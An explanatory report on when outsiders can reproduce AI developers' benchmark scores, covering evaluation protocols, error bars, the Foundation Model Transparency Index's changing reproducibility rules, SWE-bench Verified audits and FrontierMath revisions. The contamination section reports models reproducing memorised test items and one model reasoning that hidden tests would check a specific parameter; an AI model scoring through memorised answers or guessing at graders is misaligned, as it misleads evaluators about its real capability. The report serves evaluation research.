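# When can an outsider reproduce an AI evaluation? Test data, protocol detail and disagreements with the developer's results

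## What does it mean to reproduce an AI evaluation from outside?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model that produces a reported result, usually a score. It consists of items (the questions or tasks) and a protocol, which is everything else that determines the result: the model version, prompts, settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. A benchmark is a named set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people use those scores to judge what the model can do, whether it suits a particular use and whether it needs regulating. An evaluation is externally reproducible if someone independent of the developer can repeat it and explain any difference between the two results.

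Outsiders want to check these scores mainly because developers produce them. A developer typically picks the tests, runs them and publishes the results, and it has customers and investors to impress. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe evaluations as advertisements and complain that developers "grade their own homework". They maintain lm-eval, a popular open-source harness, which is the software that feeds items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. A published score can mislead without any cheating, for example if the developer chooses tasks that suit its model, uses a prompt that raises the score, or reports a single run with no error bar. Developers can also make honest mistakes, since according to Biderman and colleagues no benchmark is trivial to implement correctly.

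### From one question to a published score

MMLU, a well-known benchmark covering 57 subjects, has multiple-choice items. An invented item of the same form is "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?", with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth, and B stored as the correct answer.

The harness first reads the item from a data file, so an outsider needs the developer's version of that file and its answer key. Small irregularities in the file can cause errors. In ARC, a benchmark of science questions, nearly all questions have four options but one has five, and code written for four can mishandle the one with five.

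Next, the harness uses a template to turn the item into a prompt. The template sets the instruction, the layout of the options and the number of solved examples, if any, that come before the question. The outsider needs the prompt's full text because changing the wording or even the whitespace can shift a model's score.

The prompt then goes to the model, and there are two common ways of getting an answer back. The harness can let the model write text until it reaches some stopping point. Or it can skip the writing and read off how probable each option is according to the model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. For a prompt *x* and a candidate answer *y* of *m* tokens, the harness adds up the logarithms of those probabilities,

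$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. No term in the sum is above zero, so longer answers tend to get lower totals, and evaluators often divide by the length of the answer in tokens or bytes to compensate. Someone who leaves out that division can end up with a different answer from the same model on the same item. So the outsider needs to know the method as well as the prompt. For written answers the sampling settings matter too, since they govern how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If the task has the model run code or work through many steps, the outsider also needs the scaffold, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated steps.

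The next step is scoring the model's answer. If the model writes "The closest planet is Mercury, so B", a rule has to extract the letter and compare it with the key. A cruder rule that accepts only a bare "B" would mark this correct answer wrong. For open-ended tasks, a second model sometimes does the grading, so the outsider also needs that model's version and instructions.

Last, the harness averages the results. If a model gets 90 of 100 history questions and 540 of 900 law questions right, its score is 63% averaged over all 1,000 questions, but 75% averaged over the two subjects. MMLU's official script averages over questions. According to Biderman and colleagues, the choice moves MMLU results by several percentage points, and papers often don't mention it.

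An outsider also needs access to the model. Meta's researchers could not run Google's PaLM, so they had to copy its results from Google's report to compare it with their first Llama model. Many developers offer access through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers. This is enough for a test with written answers, but many APIs do not return the token probabilities that the probability method requires. The outsider also pays for every prompt.

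The model also has to stay the same. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators. One is whether the developer identifies each version of a model and guarantees that the model behind a given version number never changes. Without that guarantee, an outsider who gets a different score may have tested a different model under the same name.

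### Three acts of reproduction

An outsider can repeat some or all of this chain. The easiest part is to recompute the score from stored answers. The developer shares item-level results, meaning the model's answer and score on each item, and the outsider reapplies the scoring rule and recalculates the average. This requires no access to the model and very little computing power. lm-eval has an option to save the model's outputs for this purpose. Recomputing catches mistakes in extraction, scoring and arithmetic. It cannot establish that the model produced those answers under the stated conditions, because the outsider has to trust the developer's file.

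In a rerun, the outsider gives the model the same items again, follows the developer's protocol and collects fresh answers. This is probably what most people mean by reproducing a benchmark score, and it requires everything listed above. Any fault in the items affects the rerun too. For example, if test questions leaked into the model's training data (contamination), even a careful rerun will produce the same inflated score.

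Some developers keep their test items private. An outsider may then be able to build a facsimile, a new set of items made from a description of the original set, and run the model on that. A lower score on the facsimile could mean that the developer's figure was wrong, or only that the new items are harder. But new items can also expose contamination that rerunning the original items would leave hidden.

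### How much chance is in a score

With a fixed scoring rule, recomputing should give the developer's number exactly. Reruns and facsimiles bring in chance, and the usual measure of it is the standard error: roughly, how far a score would typically stray from its long-run value through luck alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. If every item scores 1 or 0, the standard error of the average is

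$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where *p* is the share of items the model gets right and *n* is the number of items. A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because *n* sits under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

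The formula describes the chance variation from which items are drawn and from how the model answers them. Both kinds affect a facsimile. A rerun uses the same items, so only the answers vary from run to run, and two honest scores should be closer together than with a facsimile.

The formula can also understate the error because it treats items as independent, and often they are not. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may well miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large. The usual intervals also rely on the central limit theorem, an approximation that works for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it tends to produce error bars that are much too narrow when a test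 has fewer than a few hundred items.

### Reproducibility, replicability and repeatability

Scientists already have words for repeating one another's work. Unfortunately, different fields have given the same words opposite meanings.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer science, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (ACM, 2020) gives its current definitions. A different team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the author's artifacts, such as software, scripts and datasets, and replicates it by obtaining it with artifacts developed completely independently. Repeatability, the weakest of ACM's terms, means only that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.

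In May 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to match other sciences. A computing paper from 2018 may well use each word in the sense the other has now. ACM's archived page of the old definitions, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), is inconsistent about reproducibility, which it labels "different experimental setup" but describes as using the same setup.

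The usage ACM moved towards matches the one in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which a committee of the US National Academies wrote at the request of Congress. The report defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. It doesn't define repeatability for its own use and leaves that term to measurement specialists, who apply it to repeated measurements by the same operator with the same equipment within a short time.

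Both bodies now use "reproducibility" for work with the original materials, but they distinguish it from replication slightly differently, ACM by who made the artifacts and the National Academies by whether there are new data. The National Academies also expect closer agreement, near bitwise in many cases of reproduction, whereas ACM accepts results that agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment and do not change the paper's main claims.

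Rerunning a language model on a benchmark fits neither scheme well. The test items are the same input data, which suggests reproduction, but the model's answers are new. In the full report, the National Academies count a comparison between two laboratories' measurements as replication because it involves new data. Neither body wrote its definitions with benchmarks like MMLU in mind, so the classifications below are judgement calls.

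| What the outsider does | ACM, since 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the score from stored answers | Reproduction | Reproduction |
| Reruns the model with the developer's items and code | Reproduction | Reproduction if the items count as the data, replication if the answers do |
| Builds a facsimile and writes new code | Replication | Replication |

From here on, this report uses "reproduction" for any of the three acts, and "recomputing", "rerun" and "facsimile" for the specific ones.

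### Validity and third-party evaluation

Whether outsiders can reproduce a score is separate from whether the test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. The National Academies illustrate a similar distinction, between precision and accuracy, with an archery target on which arrows can land close together but far from the centre.

Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model, on the easier part of ARC in two formats. The model scored 72.4% when the harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. When the prompt listed the options with letters and the model had to pick a letter, it scored 26.5%, about what guessing would give. Anyone with lm-eval can rerun either test and should get much the same score. But someone who saw only the second result would conclude that the model knew almost no science, when its trouble was with the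 answer format, and reproducing the score would not reveal that mistake.

In a third-party evaluation, an outsider runs a test of its own choosing, which need not resemble anything the developer did. The index by Bommasani and colleagues has one indicator for whether outsiders can reproduce the developer's evaluations, which accepts public data or a description good enough for a "reasonable facsimile", and a separate indicator for third-party evaluation. A developer can satisfy one without the other. If it makes its model downloadable but does not describe its own tests, outsiders can run any evaluation they like but cannot check the published scores. If it keeps the model in-house but releases the test items and the model's stored answers, outsiders can recompute the score even though they cannot test the model themselves.

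## What written test exists, and how has it changed?

The best-known written test for reproducing a developer's evaluations is number 45 of the 100 indicators that Bommasani and colleagues drew up for the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) in 2023. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question with a paragraph of notes for the scorers, and a "yes" earns the developer one point. The question in number 45 is whether outsiders can reproduce the evaluations of the model's capabilities. Number 44 covers whether the developer evaluated those capabilities rigorously and published the results by the time of release. The question in number 45 is vague on its own, so its scoring depends almost entirely on the notes.

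### The 2023 wording, clause by clause

The first condition in the notes is that the test items are public, or that the developer describes them well enough for an outsider to build a "reasonable facsimile". Bommasani and colleagues did not define "reasonable", so a scorer has to judge how close the copy must be. They also made no provision for recomputing a score from stored answers, so a developer that published its item-level results, but neither the items nor a description of them, would get no credit under this clause.

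The developer should also describe the protocol in enough detail that "any discrepancies with the developer's results can be resolved". Bommasani and colleagues define the required detail by this purpose instead of listing what a developer must disclose, such as prompts, sampling settings and the number of attempts. A list from 2023 might well have missed things that matter for later models.

However, the clause is hard for scorers to apply. Nobody can be sure whether a description can explain a discrepancy until someone repeats the evaluation and gets a different number, and the FMTI's scorers judge documents rather than rerun tests. Also, not every omission matters. In the earlier MMLU example, a model scored 63% averaged over questions and 75% averaged over subjects. If the developer reported 75% without naming its method, an outsider who got 63% could try the other average and find the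 match. An outsider could not recover an unpublished prompt this way, because there are far too many possible wordings to try.

Bommasani and colleagues admit that no "authoritative or consensus standard" exists for calling an evaluation externally reproducible. When they make similar admissions elsewhere in the index, they tend to score leniently. For the software frameworks a developer used, for example, they say that no agreed list exists, so they accept an incomplete one.

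Number 45 is lenient because scorers presume that any evaluation on a standard benchmark is reproducible enough "for the purposes of this index". The protocol clause therefore doesn't matter for most published scores. A standard benchmark gives an outsider the items and usually a scoring rule, but the developer still makes choices that can move a score by several points, as Biderman and colleagues found, and number 45 doesn't require the developer to describe them.

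It also means that number 45 adds little to number 44. According to the notes on number 44, results on standard broad-coverage benchmarks are likely to be enough for the point. A developer that published scores on two or three well-known tests could expect both that point and the one for reproducibility, without describing its protocol.

The presumption has a practical justification. Scoring ten developers on 100 indicators meant 1,000 decisions, and checking the protocol behind every benchmark score would have been a separate research project. The phrase "for the purposes of this index" suggests that Bommasani and colleagues knew they were taking a shortcut. But a reader who sees a point for "external reproducibility" can't tell that it may have been awarded because the benchmark is well known.

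To earn the point, a developer needs "multiple" reproducible evaluations, but the notes do not require most of its evaluations to be reproducible. A developer that reports 20 evaluations could presumably pass with two, and could choose the two easiest to share.

The last clause lets a developer pass without a reproducible evaluation. If the developer justifies why it is not possible to make an evaluation reproducible, the justification "may be sufficient to score this point". Taken literally, "possible" is a strict condition, since wanting to keep a test private doesn't make sharing it impossible. The word "may" leaves the decision to the scorer. If the scorer accepts the justification, the developer earns the same single point as it would for a reproducible evaluation, and the total score doesn't show the difference.

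The indicator concerns only whether outsiders could reproduce an evaluation, so the notes don't require that anyone has done so. They also don't require the developer to let outsiders use the model. Two separate indicators cover access, one for sending prompts to the model and one for downloading its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In principle, a developer could pass indicator 45 for a model that no outsider can run.

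### The four sister indicators

Bommasani and colleagues used almost the same notes for four other kinds of evaluation.

| Indicator | What the developer evaluated | Reproducible evaluations needed | Presumption for standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Capabilities | Several | Yes |
| 53 | Unintentional harm, such as bias and toxicity | Several | Yes |
| 55 | Intentional harm, such as fraud and weapons design | Several | Yes |
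| 60 | Mitigations | Several | No |
| 63 | Trustworthiness, such as reliability and calibration | One | Yes |

In all five, a scorer may accept a justification in place of reproducibility.

Mitigations are changes a developer makes to a model to reduce its risks, such as training it to refuse certain requests. According to the notes on number 60, a reproducible evaluation of a mitigation will usually include details of a comparison with a baseline, which may be a version of the model without the mitigation. Suppose a model complies with 3% of harmful requests. The mitigation achieved a lot if the unmitigated version complied with 60%, but nothing if that version also complied with 3%. An outsider needs both numbers to check the claim, but the developer may have withheld the unmitigated version because it is more dangerous. The outsider could then rerun the test to check the 3%, but not the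 size of the improvement.

Bommasani and colleagues do not explain why they left the benchmark presumption out of number 60. The reason may be the comparison with a baseline model, since a public benchmark gives everyone the same items but not that model.

Indicator 63 sets a lower bar for trustworthiness because it matches the indicator before it, which also requires only one evaluation. Each reproducibility indicator follows one on whether the developer ran that kind of evaluation at all, and for capabilities, harms and mitigations, that earlier indicator requires several evaluations.

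Keeping the presumption for intentional harm seems odd at first, because developers have the most reason to keep questions about building weapons private. The presumption would help only a developer that used a public test of such harms. A developer with a private test would have to describe the items well enough for someone to write a facsimile, or persuade the scorer that it could not describe them that fully.

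### The stricter rule of 2025

The second edition of the index, published in May 2024, kept all 100 indicators. The third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), left only nine unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. It gives the "unclear standard" for external reproducibility in past editions as one reason for the changes. A developer must now publish open-source code and prompts to claim that an evaluation is reproducible.

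Five indicators became three, one each for capabilities, risks and mitigations. The risks indicator combines the old ones on unintentional harm, intentional harm and trustworthiness. To support the new rule, Wan and colleagues cite work by Biderman and colleagues on how much seemingly minor implementation details can change results. They also cite the Open Source Initiative, which stresses public artifacts such as code in its definition of open-source AI.

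The new rule is much easier to apply. A scorer checks whether the code and prompts are provided, instead of imagining a future disagreement and judging whether the developer's description would settle it. The rule also makes technical sense, because code records choices that a developer may not think to write down, such as how the harness handles the one ARC question with five options or what it does when the model gives no clear answer.

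The written test will still misjudge some cases. Suppose a developer publishes the full text of its prompts, uses public multiple-choice questions and explains its scoring in two exact sentences. A competent programmer could rebuild that evaluation in an afternoon, but it would fail the written test because the code isn't public. The test can also pass an evaluation that nobody can reproduce. For example, a developer might publish its prompts and code, but the code sends every answer to a grading model that the developer has since withdrawn.

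To meet the 2025 definition, a developer must disclose code and prompts that allow an outsider to reproduce the evaluation. Neither the definition nor Wan and colleagues' explanation of the change mentions a facsimile or a justification. Both may still be accepted, because every indicator also has longer notes, which often contain exceptions.

Some of the exceptions for other indicators are generous. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which publishes the index, prints the notes beside each company's answers. According to the notes in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the code a developer releases for training and running a model need not match the code it used internally. If scorers took the same view of evaluation code, a developer could publish a tidied-up harness that never produced the reported score. A developer can also earn the point for energy use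 without giving a figure, if it explains what information it lacks and why.

Wan and colleagues adopted a similar but broader policy for information that a developer would have to get from another company. If a contract forbids disclosure, they generally award the point as long as the developer is clear about the contractual obligation. Their example is a cloud provider that holds the data on energy use. A developer could make the same argument about a test set it licensed from another firm, though Wan and colleagues do not discuss that case. The index therefore still gives credit when a developer has a good reason for not disclosing something, though it may no longer do so for evaluations.

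The new definition also does not mention test data. "Prompts" can mean the complete text the model receives, including the question, or only the template into which the harness inserts the question. If it means the complete text, the developer has to publish its test items and can no longer rely on a facsimile. If templates are enough, a developer could pass with a private test that no outsider can rerun, and the 2025 rule would be stricter than the old one on protocol but looser on data.

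### One disclosure under both rules

A hypothetical announcement shows how much the two rules differ. A developer reports that its new model scores 84% on MMLU and 91% on ARC. It says it showed the model five solved examples before each question and asked for the letter of the correct option. It doesn't publish its code or prompts.

Both benchmarks are public, so the test items cause no difficulty under the 2023 rule. But the developer should fail on the protocol clause alone, because the announcement leaves out which five examples it used, how it worded the instruction and whether the harness read a written answer or compared the probabilities of the answer letters. An outsider who gets 79% on MMLU cannot tell which of these caused the gap from the developer's score.

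But MMLU and ARC are standard benchmarks, so the scorer assumes that both evaluations are reproducible enough. Two evaluations count as "multiple", so the developer gets the point. It would not have gotten the point for MMLU alone, whereas number 63 requires only one reproducible test of trustworthiness.

In 2025 the same announcement fails because the developer has provided no code and has described its prompts without disclosing them. The developer could fix this with little work by publishing its scripts and templates, or by naming the exact version and settings of a public harness such as lm-eval and adding any prompts of its own. A scorer would probably accept the second option, since the definition does not require the developer to have written the code.

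Suppose the developer replaces both benchmarks with two private tests, one of 300 chemistry questions and one of 300 law questions, and publishes its code and prompt templates. The 2023 presumption no longer applies, so the developer must either describe each test well enough for an outsider to build a facsimile or offer an excuse that the scorer accepts. In 2025, the developer passes as long as prompt templates count as prompts.

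### How many developers passed

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in 2025. Most published results of some kind, and very few published the means to repeat them.

| Subject of the evaluation | Companies that published results | Companies that published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks | 4 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effect of mitigations | 3 | 0 |

The image-generation company Midjourney was the only company with no capabilities results. Four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evaluations of how well their mitigations work. Each of these three earned four of the five points for mitigations, missing only the one for reproducibility.

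Releasing a model's weights is not enough to pass on capabilities. Both companies that passed let anyone download their models, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also released the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues assessed, and all three failed.

AI21 Labs and IBM also missed one point in the capabilities group. No company earned that point, which was given for measuring and disclosing how much the training data overlap with the test data, since this would reveal contamination.

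In 2023, none of the ten developers provided a reproducible evaluation of its mitigations, the same result as in 2025. OpenAI passed for capabilities, since GPT-4 earned all five points in that group. No developer evaluated multiple intentional harms, so number 55 had almost nothing to apply to, and a developer could hardly have earned it without an accepted excuse. Hugging Face, Inflection and Amazon earned no points for risks, so they failed on both kinds of harm.

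OpenAI's record shows why these results do not form a trend. GPT-4 passed on capabilities in 2023, although OpenAI's technical report openly withheld the model's size, its hardware and the construction of its training data. The company's o3 model failed in 2025, earning only one of the four capabilities points, for publishing evaluations. OpenAI may have become more secretive about its tests, but the rule change could have produced the same result with no change in what OpenAI disclosed, because standard benchmarks no longer earned an automatic pass.

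The method of collecting information also changed. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues searched for public information themselves. In 2024, 14 companies prepared their own reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The mean total score rose from 37 to 58 on the same indicators, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these new disclosures. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six more, and the mean score fell to about 41.

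The list of companies also changed. Six appear in all three editions, and each had a different model assessed in 2025 than in 2023. Comparing results across the years seems fairly safe only for mitigations, because no company passed under the loose 2023 rule or the strict 2025 rule.

### How reliable the scores are

In the 2025 edition, two members of the research team independently scored each company on each indicator, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They disagreed on 138 and settled those by discussion. The agreement rate was 89.4%, up from 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024.

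Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Two scorers who each awarded points at random to 41% of the indicators would agree about 52% of the time (0.41² + 0.59²). The actual rate of 89.4% is well above that, so the scorers evidently applied the criteria in much the same way. But that rate covers the whole index, and the three reproducibility indicators, scored for 13 companies, account for only 39 indicator-company pairs, or 3% of the total. The scorers could have disagreed on all 39 and still reached 89.4% overall, though this is unlikely because missing code is easy to notice.

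After the initial scoring, the companies can reply. All ten did in 2023, and eight contested some of their scores. In 2025 each company had a week for its first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The replies probably remove many mistakes, since a company knows where its own documents are, but they also make the final score partly a measure of how much effort a company put into the process. AI21 Labs and IBM, the only companies with a pass for reproducibility, had both prepared their own reports.

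If a company does not take part, its score depends on the researchers finding what it has published. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For about 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and for about eight it missed information they had found. The researchers combined the findings before scoring, which should have helped, but a code repository that neither search found would still count as missing. They also accept only what the company itself has published. If an independent group wrote working code for DeepSeek's evaluations and DeepSeek never mentioned it, DeepSeek would get no credit.

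The larger limitation is that scorers check whether a company has disclosed something, but not necessarily whether it is right. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the second edition's report on the Granite model, IBM gave the amount of computation used to train the model as "120+120 TFLOPs". The scorers recorded 240 teraFLOPs and awarded the point. A teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. By IBM's own later measurement, a single Nvidia A100 chip running a Granite model performs about 75 teraFLOPs every second, so 240 would take it roughly three seconds. According to the same report, training used 256 of these chips for 2,208 hours. IBM had probably given a speed where the index required a total.

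In the same report, the scorers gave IBM a point for disclosing any additional dependencies, meaning things a developer needs to build the model besides data, computing power and code. The notes allow the point only if the developer describes these dependencies or makes clear that there are none, but the scorers wrote that IBM's technical report neither discusses any nor states explicitly that there are none.

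Neither example concerns an evaluation, and two doubtful rulings out of 100 would not discredit an index. But the 2025 scoring procedure works the same way, with two people reading what a company has disclosed. Wan and colleagues describe no step in which anyone runs the released code. IBM's pass on capabilities therefore means IBM published code and prompts that looked sufficient to the scorers. An outsider would still have to check whether the code and prompts produce IBM's published numbers.

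## When is public test data enough?

The 2023 presumption that a standard benchmark is reproducible works well for MMLU, because anyone can download the questions and answer key that the developer used. Newer benchmarks often have more parts, and most of the items in some well-known ones are secret.

### What the data include

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, became a standard entry in model announcements after OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-validated subset of the older SWE-bench. Each of its 500 items is a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees, and the model gets credit only if every test passes.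 One group fails on the old code and should pass on a correct fix, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else.

An outsider therefore needs the reports, the old code, the hidden tests and a computer set up the way each project requires. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. Evaluators usually deal with this by running each item in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and software.

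The container's contents can change the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many developers' models, describes its own setup in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch blocks internet access and deletes each project's history from after the problem report, because that history contains the human programmer's fix. An outsider who used the same 500 items but left the history in place might get a higher score if the model looked up the answers.

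Other evaluations require more than the test questions. If people grade the answers, the outsider needs their grading rubric. If the model has to book a flight on a website, the outsider needs a saved copy of the site, because the prices and layout of a live site change. If a mathematics test has no reference answers, the outsider has to solve the problems before grading the model's answers.

The phrase "publicly available" in the 2023 notes also covers several degrees of access. Some sites require users to identify themselves and promise not to repost the items, which is a small nuisance for someone checking a score. Licences can be a bigger obstacle. A firm that audits models for a fee cannot use a test whose licence forbids commercial use, and an outsider who may not republish the items will struggle to show others why their result differs.

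### Subsets

A developer may not have used all of the test data, even when all of it is public. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 items and that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the rest and used all 500. Epoch itself uses 484, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines, typically because their tests need internet access or because the project's code is incompatible with the software specified for it.

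These reasons are innocent, but leaving items out makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose a model solves 358 of 477 items, or 75.1%. Its score on the full benchmark of 500 would be 71.6% if it failed the other 23 items and 76.2% if it solved them all. An outsider who runs all 500 and gets 72% needs to know which items the developer left out, because knowing only how many doesn't help much.

Epoch excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 items, which probably has little effect on scores. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 items on the official leaderboard, and Epoch calculates that it would have scored 59.8% without the 16. In the worst case, a model that solves the other 484 items and fails all 16 would lose 3.2 points on the full set. Epoch thinks this unlikely because at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16.

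The 2023 presumption doesn't require a developer to name the items it dropped, or even to say that it dropped any. The 2025 rule might reveal them indirectly, if the published code lists them.

### Versions

A benchmark's items can also change while its name stays the same. The developers of SWE-bench have repaired faulty items over the years, and Epoch has changed the list of tests for one item in its own copy. Those edits were minor, but FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems, changed far more.

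On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to the change log on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, at the level of research mathematics.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
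|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Corrections like these can change a score a great deal with no change in the model. For example, a model would score 40% if its answers matched the reference answers on 20 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If it had also correctly answered six problems whose reference answers were wrong, and failed all seven problems that Epoch later removed, the same answers would score 26 out of 43, or 60%, on the second version.

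Smaller corrections had already affected results. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two problems that the model should have been credited with solving. Epoch was using a private set of 48 problems, so two problems are worth about four percentage points.

An outsider can allow for such changes if the developer names the version and the maintainer keeps the old one. Epoch AI put dates in its version names. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, for example, distinguishes "frontiermath-2025-02-28-public" from the private set of the same date. If a maintainer overwrites the file, nobody can rerun the test behind an older score. The presumption in the 2023 notes doesn't require the developer to name a version, so a developer could have written only "FrontierMath" and left readers to guess which version it meant.

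### Flawed tests

If the developer uses all the items, names the version and publishes everything, outsiders can rerun the test, but the test may still be bad. In its 2026 article, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any fault they found. The engineers concluded that 82 of the items (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the problem description.

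In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct fix doesn't need. In one item, the model must make a tool called pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

In another 26 items, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One of these items came from a fix for three separate faults in a mathematical function, but its description mentioned only one. A model that fixes that fault still fails the tests for the other two. The remaining seven items had other problems.

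The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose items that a strong model often failed, where one would expect more unfair tests. But the 82 items it found faulty are already 16% of the full 500. Epoch had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, so either that was too low or OpenAI's engineers judged more harshly. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 items. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can be passed, though some might be too easy.

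A careful rerun of these items would confirm the score without exposing any of these faults. But because the test data is public, OpenAI could name the faulty items and print their tests, and readers can look them up and disagree. With a private benchmark, readers would have to take the auditor's word. Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the faults quickly. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate items to remove these problems, and the audit came a year and a half later.

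OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### Contamination

The main risk of publishing a test is that models may learn the answers. The risk is especially high for SWE-bench Verified because both the benchmark and the projects it draws on are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly call for. According to the model's written reasoning, the parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

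OpenAI then tested whether three models, two of them from other developers, could reproduce details of the test items. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human-written fix and the tests for each item, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. A separate model judged how much each answer revealed. All three models could reproduce details of some items. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem description and the exact fix when given only an item's identification number.

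An obvious weakness of the method is that GPT-5 knew the answers and could give them away in its questions. OpenAI had another model check for such leaks in the strongest cases and reviewed its published examples by hand. Those examples are convincing, but OpenAI's article doesn't give the share of items that each model remembered, so a reader can't tell how many points of a score came from memory. The models may also have learned the fixes from the projects themselves without seeing the benchmark, though this would inflate their scores just the same.

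Rerunning an evaluation can't reveal contamination, so the developer is much better placed than an outsider to check for it. The developer can search its training data for the test items, report how many it finds, and score those items separately from the rest. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al., 2025) gave no company the point for disclosing this train-test overlap, not even IBM, whose total of 95 out of 100 is the highest in the index's history. An outsider without the training data can only look for indirect signs of contamination, as OpenAI did with Claude and Gemini.

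OpenAI suggests that benchmark publishers put their benchmarks behind a password, and that developers strictly filter their training data for canary strings. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that publishers put in every file so that developers can find and remove copies. It works only if people who repost the items keep the string and developers filter for it. Neither measure would have protected SWE-bench Verified much, because its fixes were on the internet before the benchmark existed.

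Developers of a test can also avoid contamination by publishing questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 mathematical conjectures that were open as of August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

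When the problems were selected, none had a known solution for a model to memorise. Anyone with Lean can also check a published proof without access to the model that wrote it. The method works only in fields where a computer can verify a correct answer that nobody has given before, and the set gradually becomes less useful as people or models solve the problems and publish the results. Epoch AI therefore lists the known solutions and compares their dates with models' training cutoffs. Seventeen of the problems now have solutions, all more recent than the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch has evaluated.

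### Held-out sets

Many evaluators prefer to keep the test items secret. A custodian holds them, runs models on them and publishes the scores. The 2023 notes cover public data and facsimiles but not this third arrangement. The notes also don't specify that a "standard benchmark" has to be public. A scorer could therefore have applied the presumption to a famous private test and declared it reproducible, even though no outsider could obtain the items.

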